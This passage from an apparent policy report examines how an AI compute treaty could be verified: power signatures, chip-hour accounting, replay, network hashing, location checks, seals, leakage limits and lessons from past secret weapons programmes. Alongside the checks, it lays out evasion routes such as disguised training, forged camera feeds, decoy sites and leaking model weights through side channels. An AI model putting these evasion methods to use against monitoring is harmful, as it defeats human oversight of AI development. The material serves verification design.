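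A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper to install. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector that tracked the repeating cycles of training found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows. Seven of the eight disguises they tested hid training in at most a quarter of the windows. The eighth varied the amount of work in each cycle, and its strongest version hid training in 73 percent of windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87 percent of runs that used this version, which also needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

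These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers had not checked their model of customer service against real measurements. They also point out that a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power use. Data centres may install such batteries legitimately, to avoid disturbing the electricity grid. Inspectors could put a second meter on the battery.

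Disguising a training run slows it down, and how much this matters depends on the compute threshold. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. With the largest slowdown, 10,000 H100s would need about nine days instead of three to perform 10^24 FLOP, and about 26 years instead of eight to perform 10^27 FLOP. A state could therefore tolerate the slowdown if it wanted to exceed a low threshold, but probably not if it wanted to exceed a high one with a modest number of chips.

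### Accounting for chip-hours

Even a perfect disguise uses up chip time. An inspector can add up the time that the declared jobs needed, compare it with the time available, and ask about the difference. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that a cloud provider could use for each customer:

compute = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips

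Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, is hard to determine precisely. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the true figure were 45 percent, they would perform an extra 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the draft treaty's limit.

Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP avoids some of this uncertainty. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. The table shows how soon a data centre could complete such a run using only the chip-hours that inspectors could not account for.

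| H100s in the data centre | 5 percent of time unexplained | 1 percent unexplained | 0.1 percent unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 months | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 1 month | 10 months |

The operator can still cheat by overstating how long each permitted job took. To prevent this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining two checks. Trusted chips would repeat some of the declared work to test the operator's claims about it, and sensors would check whether the declared jobs accounted for all of the data centre's activity.

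Power draw alone is a poor measure of how much computation a data centre performs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the computation that could be hidden within a given power record. Kimpson and colleagues, who cite that analysis, say that power only weakly constrains a determined cheat. One reason is that chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which leaves arithmetic capacity that a hidden job could use. They say the limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can repeat the declared work.

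### Snapshots and replay

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips log their activity so that a verifier could later check compliance with rules on large training runs. The log of a training run can include snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. *OVIG* (2026) describes an earlier scheme of this kind, Proof-of-Learning, in which the developer also records which data the model processed between snapshots. In one form of replay, a verifier loads a snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data and code, and compares the result with the following snapshot.

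An honest replay may not match the original run exactly, because chips round their results and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly. These differences can grow as training continues. A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance, especially when the snapshots are far apart. OVIG is meant to reduce this problem by comparing the gradients while allowing for the drift between honest runs on different hardware.

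Replay can also be expensive, because the verifier needs hardware that can hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to replay only part of the model. The developer divides the model into blocks of layers and records what passes between them. The verifier then picks one block and repeats its calculation inside a protected part of a chip.

Replaying the answers of a finished model is easier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports replaying them exactly without slowing the model down, and correctly predicting its precise outputs on four types of Nvidia chip. If exact replay works across a whole data centre, an operator can no longer blame rounding for a difference between the original and replayed answers.

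Inspectors can check a small random sample of jobs, as long as the operator has committed to its records before learning which jobs they will pick. Suppose that 1 percent of the declared jobs are false and that replay always exposes a false one. If inspectors replay 300 jobs, the chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false job. The result is the same whether the data centre ran 100,000 jobs or a billion. If only 0.1 percent of jobs are false, 300 replays have a 26 percent chance of catching one, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

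Jobs vary in size, so inspectors should sample chip-hours instead of jobs. Otherwise, an operator could enter an entire forbidden run as one job among a million. For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes up about 0.8 percent of a year's chip-hours, and 300 random samples would find it about 91 percent of the time. With 100,000 H100s, the run takes up only 0.08 percent, and the chance falls to 21 percent. Inspectors would need about 3,750 samples to raise it to 95 percent. They would also have to sample throughout the year, because a check in December would do little to detect a run that finished in January.

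A successful replay shows that the declared job would have produced the recorded result, but the chips could have done other work too, so the verifier also has to account for their time.

### Fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves

An operator could still invent the records it gives to inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this with devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each device computes hashes of the traffic, which are short codes calculated from the data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the matching data, which the operator sends to a secure facility for replay. If the operator has changed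 the data, the hashes won't match.

The devices also alter parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as spare fields in the addressing information and the exact timing of each packet. Neither side has to trust a processor built by the other, because passive splitters in the optical fibres let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, and both sides contribute to any random numbers the devices need.

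The main remaining leak is through the models' answers, because an operator can hide information in any small differences that replay has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could therefore leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

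Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They had not yet tested the design in hardware. The design depends on inspectors ruling out any other route out of the building, such as a hidden cable or radio. It is meant only to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving, so a state could still train a model and use it inside the declared data centre, where even short answers might be valuable.

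### The problem of reinforcement learning

Several proposals would slow training by limiting communication between racks. Pre-training needs a lot of this communication, but reinforcement learning may not, because most of its computation is spent running the model on problems, just as it would be run for a customer. A program scores the model's attempts, and the developer updates the weights to favour the successful ones.

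Clymer argues that a state could use its declared data centres to produce the attempts, while a hidden site with perhaps 5 percent of its compute calculated the updates. The state would have to move new weights into the declared data centres and the best attempts out. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second for each rack, about the lowest that would not disrupt normal service, a three-gigabyte piece of a model would take eight hours to arrive. Developers normally update the weights every few minutes, but Clymer thinks training could tolerate the delay.

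Clymer bases the 5 percent figure on the record of intelligence agencies, whose past estimates of other states' hidden weapons had a median error of about 15 percent. If only 1.5 percent of chips went untraced, as Plan A forecasts, a hidden site could process fewer attempts, so the declared chips would contribute less.

In Clymer's view, any one of three checks would probably defeat the scheme with current training methods:

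- The verifier accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory in the declared data centres.
- Operators wipe the servers' memory every few minutes and reload only approved models, so a slow upload never finishes.
- Replay becomes precise enough that less than 0.01 percent of the output can differ without explanation. Clymer says that existing prototypes tolerated about 1 percent.

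Clymer guesses that it would take at least a year to find training methods that get around these checks, unless AI systems were rapidly speeding up the research. Nobody had demonstrated any of the three at the necessary level when Clymer wrote the essay, but a note added later calls memory accounting and precise replay "probably workable".

Plan A combines several of these measures. It would remove the fast network between racks, limit the slower one, wipe memory regularly, and replay a sample of the traffic using only approved models and software. In principle, this counters Clymer's scheme well, because a model that changes after every update would not be on the approved list and its answers would not match the replay.

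How well this would work in practice is still uncertain. Memory wipes are far from ready. In an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a provable wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Traffic limits that suit text models would severely restrict models that process or produce video, and looser limits would make it easier to send in new weights.

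Companies will keep wanting to add new software to an approved list, and somebody has to decide whether each addition could be used for training. The rules could instead limit how much data and computation any single replayed job may use. A request a million tokens long takes up a few megabytes. To replay one training step for a model with a trillion weights, the verifier would need the saved state of the whole model, about 16 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight. A limit between those sizes might exclude ordinary training without anyone having to read the code, though developers would have a strong incentive to find training methods that fit under it.

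### Trade secrets and military exemptions

Replay requires some of a company's most valuable property, including its model weights and software, and its customers' private messages. Hashes protect this material until the verifier asks for a sample, but a computer then has to process that sample. The company may fear that a computer supplied by the verifier would leak the material, while the verifier may fear that one supplied by the company would give false results.

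A strict limit on how fast data can leave the replay facility protects large secrets, such as models, much better than small ones, such as training methods. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Leaked methods matter less under Plan A, which requires companies to publish their research anyway, but customers' messages would still need protection.

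Cryptography may eventually solve part of this problem. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an approved model produced a given answer without revealing the model's weights. Generating the proof can take around a million times as much computation as generating the answer. A verifier could still request proofs for one token in a billion, which would add about 0.1 percent to the data centre's computation. But each proof may have to cover all the text before the token, which could require thousands of times more computation.

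Armed forces would be even less willing than companies to let outsiders replay their work, and a government might insist on exempting military data centres. A small exemption would be dangerous under the draft treaty, because one container of chips on an exempt base could exceed the training limit within a year. The same container would be harmless under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. An agreement with a low threshold would therefore have to cover military chips, perhaps with only the least revealing checks, such as chip counts and power readings.

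### Front companies that rent chips

A state may not need its own chips, because it could rent them. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A newly formed company could plausibly claim to be spending that much on a chatbot. Chinese companies' use of data centres in Malaysia and Thailand shows that training abroad is practical.

A cloud provider can detect forbidden training more easily than a verifier facing a hostile state can. Rahman and Tajdari note that a tenant controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the hardware and the software beneath them. The tenant therefore can't forge the chips' readings, though it can still try to disguise the work. The provider also knows exactly how many chip-hours it has sold to each customer.

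The customer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting the work among ten providers, each of which would see only 70,000 chip-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers share information to catch this, and that audits concentrate on heavy users in high-risk countries. Sharing works only if providers can tell that their customers are connected, so identity checks have to establish who owns and pays for a company as well as its registered name. Otherwise, ten shell companies with different directors would look like ten small customers.

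Identity checks would be weakest against a genuine business that a government had secretly bought or persuaded to help, because such a company could have real customers and years of accounts. The provider would then have to rely on classifying the work or replaying samples of it. It would still have a reason to look closely if its own government were party to the agreement and could punish it for hosting a forbidden run.

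## Checking whether the instruments are being deceived

Every check on a declared data centre relies on equipment that the monitored state can physically reach. The state controls the building and the staff, and may have made some of the chips, so any reading might be false. The best protection is to measure the same activity in several independent ways, because a state that falsifies one reading then has to falsify all the others to match.

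### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official laboratory emissions tests from steering, speed, air pressure and running time. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015.

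Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators retested them and found emissions still too high. The company admitted the deception only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

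An AI chip could similarly run software that follows the rules whenever it detects an inspector's test program. Inspectors would need to use their own instruments during ordinary work as well as announced tests. They would also need to act faster than the car regulators did, because a forbidden training run could be over within days. The road results showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and 16 months passed between their publication and Volkswagen's admission.

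### A chip's statement of its location

Some chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about themselves. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it an unpredictable message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the position.

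A state can delay a chip's reply, but it can't make the signal travel faster than light. Internet routes are indirect, so the verifier has to allow some extra time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a fast private connection could exploit this allowance to make a distant chip appear close. Someone who took over one of the servers could also falsify its timings. The paper recommends a register of where each chip should be and a dense network of servers near countries where diversion is likely. It puts the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

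Timed replies suit export controls better than a treaty. Even a one-millisecond reply places a chip only within 100 kilometres, which may be enough to tell whether it is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a hidden one in the same city. Chips in crates or warehouses can't reply.

Nvidia already has a commercial version. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will also send inspectors, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports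 that the customer installs the software, and that an Nvidia official said it would locate chips about as well as other internet services can. Under a treaty, the customer installing the software could be the state under suspicion.

Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks on exported chips. In March 2026, an industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the checks were feasible. Both could be right, since a check can be feasible to install and still be defeated by a government with a laboratory.

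If someone extracts the key that signs a chip's replies, a decoy in the declared building could answer every message correctly while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge produces a different fingerprint, so a decoy can't reuse an old reply.

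In tests on 24 H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs always did. With so few chips tested, the true rate for paired runs could be as low as 98.5 percent, which would mean 1,500 false alarms in a check of 100,000 chips. The program's running time of about 2.9 seconds is a bigger problem. An operator who ran it 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometres without changing the total delay. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport or temperature changes, or whether an attacker could imitate them.

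### Cameras and seals

Inspectors can use cameras to monitor declared chips between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating cases, and United Nations inspectors put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. But an operator might now replace the live picture with one that AI generates in real time.

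A forged video would have to respond correctly to surprises to be convincing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that inspectors ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Each camera should also be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. Laser scanners could check for movement independently, since a forged video would not change their readings.

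Seals show whether somebody has opened a device. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests embedding electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' positions beforehand, so a forger would have to reproduce every one exactly. Such a seal helps only against tampering after manufacture. To detect tunnelling, the paper proposes placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack. The plate would shatter if anyone drilled through it.

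Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish enclosures that reveal tampering from those that respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. They think the first kind is enough to verify past work, as long as tampering with many devices would be noticed. An agreement that relied on limiting a chip's future use would need the second kind, because a state that had decided to leave the agreement would no longer care whether its tampering was detected.

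### Power and network meters

Inspectors could detect a power meter that reads too low by comparing it with a meter at the substation, which measures the electricity entering the site, and with the heat leaving the site, calculated from the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The least accurate instrument limits the precision of this comparison. At a 100-megawatt site, an error of 1 percent could hide about 1,000 H100s.

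Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps that send the verifier hashes of all data that enters and leaves. Disabling a tap would leave a gap in the hashes. To avoid a gap, an operator would have to make the tap produce false hashes and later supply data that matched them and passed replay.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests an independent check that times a server's answers to questions about the contents of its memory. A server can read its own memory in 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A slow answer could therefore show that the data was not where the operator said, perhaps because an undeclared job occupied the memory. Nobody had yet demonstrated this across a data-centre network.

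### Decoy sites

A state could also show inspectors a whole building of decoys. In the Supermicro case, the alleged deception included copied serial numbers and a defendant who posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors check the identities of the people who meet them and test that the equipment works.

A decoy data center filled with empty server cases would fail a power reading. Electric heaters could reproduce the power draw and heat, but not the results of a large computation that inspectors chose on the spot. Older chips might perform the computation too slowly. A connection to real chips elsewhere could supply the right answers, so inspectors would have to cut or monitor the building's outside links during the test. A decoy that passed all of these checks without outside help would need about as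 much real computing power as the state had declared.

Inspectors could also ask for particular chips. The same paper proposes that owners send randomly selected chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. As with replayed jobs, 300 random requests would probably expose an owner who was missing 1 percent of the registered chips. Replacing chips is already routine, and one research centre had to replace about 0.45 percent of its chips each year. But two days is long enough to fetch a chip from a hidden site in the same country, so under a treaty, inspectors would do better to choose chips inside the building and remove them immediately.

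A state could also build several suspicious-looking decoy sites so that inspectors waste their limited visits on them. Each decoy would need a convincing power supply and cooling plant, which would be expensive for a large site but not for one the size of a shipping container.

### Who builds the instruments

Each side may distrust any instrument the other has built, and inspecting the chips inside would not rule out tampering. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behaviour by changing how its silicon was treated during manufacture, without adding or moving any circuits. The change would have been very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

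Security features inside AI chips are therefore a weak basis for monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that chips would need unusually secure versions of these features, and that states might have to replace chips that lack them.

Cankaya proposes a system in which the only parts both sides must trust contain no electronics. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. Splitters would send identical data to at least three computers, including one trusted by the monitored state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result would leave the room only if all the computers agreed. They would need different designs and suppliers, or one flaw could affect them all. A dishonest computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately disagreeing, so the parties would have to agree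 on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

Joint manufacture has a precedent in CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads. It runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and inspectors see only whether the warhead passed. But AI verification needs much more complex machines. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during chip production. It proposes that neutral organisations carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

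Random destructive testing would further deter tampering. Suppose a verifier delivers 20 identical meters and the host picks ten at random to dismantle. If the verifier has altered one, the host has an even chance of picking it. If the verifier has altered five, the chance that the host picks none of them is under 2 percent. The deterrent depends on a laboratory being able to recognise an altered meter, which the silicon example makes doubtful for complex chips.

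The same method is very expensive for AI servers. At the $4 million per rack that MIRI assumes, dismantling ten racks could destroy $40 million of equipment. If 1 percent of racks contained hidden hardware, a sample of ten would have only a 10 percent chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require dismantling about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion. Inspectors could instead x-ray racks, or dismantle only the cheaper parts where hidden hardware would be most useful.

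### What can leak from a monitored cluster

A state might get data past the network taps through radio emissions, vibrations or electrical signals in power lines. MIRI cites an experiment that sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall using only the emissions of ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 65 days to transmit.

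MIRI argues that verifiers should limit this leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The maximum rate of a hidden channel is:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with jammers. Limiting a channel with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit per second would require noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost at most 0.5 percent as much as the servers, but the study took three weeks and its author is unsure what the power filters would cost.

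The table shows what a limit of 5 kilobits per second would mean.

| Data | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| Small set of added weights for an existing model | 100 megabytes | 2 days |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 51 years |

The limit of 5 kilobits per second would stop a state from moving a large model out of the cluster, or using the cluster in a training run spread over several sites. Even with infrequent, heavily compressed updates, each site in a run training a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 600 times that rate. But the limit still allows about 100 words of text per second, so a state could secretly train or run a model inside the cluster and send out weapon designs or computer code.

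The limit also has to apply to the whole building. MIRI's example puts an enclosure around every eight racks, or 576 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 174 enclosures, and if each leaked 5 kilobits per second, together they could send the 70-billion-parameter model out of the building in about a week. Guards would also have to search people for drives.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to limit messages hidden in the cluster's permitted output by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts that output. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter if they leak from the room where the verifier's computers replay confidential work, so leakage from that room needs a much stricter limit.

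### Prototypes and testing by late 2026

| Device | Stage | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Nvidia product for data centres | Researchers tried a rudimentary version on H100s |
| Chip fingerprint | Working program | 24 H200s, with no attempts to imitate them |
| Power probe on a chip's supply cable | Working laboratory set-up | Single H200s, including disguised training |
| Network tap that both sides can check | Design based on existing parts | No hardware test published |
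| Filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic | University prototype on a programmable switch | Laboratory tests; nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that a treaty would probably need |
| Memory wipe | Early experiment | One rack, only partly wiped |
| Shielded enclosure with jammers | Design | None |

Ordinary network taps are a mature technology. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But the exchange owns both the taps and the network, so it doesn't face an operator who wants the taps to fail. MIRI expects states to want to build a prototype of its enclosure and have experts attack it before relying on the design.

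Building protections into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would displace older ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on devices added to existing servers, with guards and inspectors to protect them.

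## Learning from people and from past secret programmes

Even if a state hides an AI project from every monitoring instrument, it still has to trust researchers, technicians, suppliers and officials to keep it secret. Each of them learns something about the work and might tell a foreign government. Past secret weapons programmes give some evidence of how often such people talk, and how long a large project can stay hidden when they don't.

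### How many people would know

Scher and colleagues reached their figure of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies by counting the contributors that six developers list for recent models. The lists range from 168 people for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and total 2,708. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled the total to allow for companies that publish no detailed list, such as Anthropic and xAI. They have less evidence that only hundreds of these people are critical. They call this a common belief and cite an interview in which the head of an Amazon research lab said fewer than 150 people are worth trusting with the compute for a leading model.

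Even if that figure is right, a hidden project might manage without those people. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical training. A member of the team that drafted the treaty guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would still improve at about a third of the current rate. But that progress would come from everyone else in the field, and a hidden project could recruit only a small fraction of them.

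Many of the people who know about a project are not researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, and notes that such lists probably leave out the crews who build and maintain data centres. Builders, guards, chip suppliers, accountants and the officials who give orders would each know part of a violation. A state that tampered with verification equipment might also need specialists in hardware security. Academics interviewed for the paper estimated that there are 100 to 200 such specialists in the United States and at least 200 in Europe, so a verifier could probably identify most of the leading ones.

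These numbers apply to large projects. A team that repeats a published training run on 80 H100s might need only a few engineers. The number of people needed will also fall if AI systems take over more of the research.

### Tracking, interviews and resident auditors

Under the draft treaty, each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to the banned research. The United States and China could also interview people who used to do the banned research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI developers. Each of these measures has a precedent. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, found peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

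Tracking can reveal a secret project when specialists disappear from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If twenty AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, a verifier would have a similar clue. Under a halt, however, law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing and change jobs, so silence would be much weaker evidence than it was in 1942. The verifier would need to know what the researchers were doing instead, and a government could invent cover jobs for them.

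Interviewers can ask several colleagues separately about the same work and look for contradictions. The draft treaty would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which would discourage anyone from revealing a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a better arrangement, in which all the relevant employees would regularly visit a building secured by the verifier. The visits would be of equal length so that the government could not tell who had talked. On a supervised computer, with the screen turned away from both sides' representatives, employees would read their employer's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true.

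A government might send impostors to interviews after teaching them the right answers. Interviewers could check them against published papers and test whether they knew what their supposed jobs required. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception.

These checks work much better at declared organisations than at a hidden site, because the verifier can summon only the people it knows about. Auditors inside a company might notice that several good engineers had left in the same month, but the verifier would probably depend on spies or people who volunteer the information to learn where they had gone.

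### Protecting and rewarding informants

The draft treaty would protect anyone who in good faith reports hidden chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden research or false declarations. This protection would cover suppliers, public officials and the informant's family. Governments could not punish informants or enforce confidentiality agreements against them, and would have to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

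Paying informants may also help. The US securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips, and reported about $600 million in awards for 2023. A treaty would need a different source of funds, since a state caught with a secret data centre is unlikely to pay a fine. Rewards also attract false reports, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation.

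A government that has decided to break the treaty may also break its promises to informants. It can choose staff for loyalty, hold their passports and watch their families. This is why Rahman gave whistleblower programmes a poor rating for use against states.

### Six secrets and how they ended

The table compares six projects that governments hid from other countries. It lists the time from the start of work to public exposure, although intelligence agencies sometimes knew about a project earlier.

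| Project | Scale | Time hidden | What concealed it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 27,000 people in the whole weapons programme | 9 years (1982–1991) | An old method that analysts had dismissed, and uncontrolled parts | War, defectors and inspections |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 50 facilities | 20 years (1972–1992) | Civilian institutes and several layers of cover stories | A senior defector in 1989, then an official admission |
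| Natanz, Iran | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 years (2000–2002) | Buried halls and a civilian cover story | An exile group, with intelligence agencies probably already aware |
| Fordow, Iran | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3 years (2006–2009) | A mountain on a military base | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | One nuclear reactor | About 6 years (2001–2007) | A plain outer building with no visible defences | Israeli intelligence and photographs from inside |
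| India's 1998 nuclear tests | Five explosive devices and a small trusted group | Several weeks | Night work and knowledge of what satellites could see | India's own announcement |

At al-Kibar, the Syrians built plain walls and a roof around the reactor to hide its resemblance to a North Korean one. They left out air defences and power lines that might have attracted attention. The building was visible to satellites for years, but only photographs from inside established what it was. Israel bombed it in September 2007.

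India's preparations for nuclear tests broke no treaty, since India had joined neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the test ban, but they are the best example here of a project that stayed secret until it had succeeded. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a test, and the American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence to persuade them to stop. From this, the officials learned what had given them away. In 1998 engineers worked mostly at night and returned their machines to the usual places before morning, and visiting scientists wore army uniforms. The shafts already existed, so the final work was brief. American officials learned of the first explosions when India announced them.

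### Iraq's electromagnets

Iraq's leaders said they began a secret enrichment programme because Israel had bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what they and other United Nations inspectors found ten years later. They estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion.

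Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions. The lighter isotope, which bombs need, bends slightly more than the heavier one, so the two reach different collectors. The United States had used this method for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned it. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts thought the method was too slow and inefficient, and most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Iraqi engineers started with published American data and used modern electronics to keep the machines running more of the time.

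The method also made procurement easier, because nobody restricted sales of the materials. Some of the magnets weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq ordered their iron cores from a European foundry as rough castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home.

The main building of the production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, measured 80 by 120 metres. The site had a 175-megawatt substation, more than enough for a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Part of its power came through an underground line from a larger substation several kilometres away. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences, because the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts noticed the plant but thought it might make centrifuges or missiles.

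Tarmiya's importance became clear partly by accident. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Bombers destroyed the site soon afterwards. The first inspectors to arrive after the war could see that Tarmiya was not a centrifuge or missile plant. During their visit, an Iraqi who claimed to have worked on the project as an electrical engineer fled the country and gave an account that helped them understand the plant.

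Inspectors then tried to find the missing machines. On 23 June 1991, guards kept them out of a military site where they had photographed crates through the fence. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they went to another compound without notice. Guards stopped them again but let some climb a water tower. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq's foreign minister sent the United Nations an account of what he called a "peaceful nuclear programme".

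That September, a defector's tip led inspectors to the room in Baghdad that held the programme's records, the New York Times reported. Iraqi forces then kept the team in a car park for four days. The team eventually brought out about 70,000 pages. The documents it found in Baghdad included designs for a bomb.

Iraq did not yet have enough material for a bomb, which typically needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq had declared only about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium from its electromagnetic machines, with average enrichments of 3 and 7.2 percent. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough.

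The main error was misinterpreting the evidence. Outsiders could see an enormous electricity supply but did not consider the process that needed it. A verifier could make the same mistake with AI by looking only for the chips and buildings that today's companies use.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

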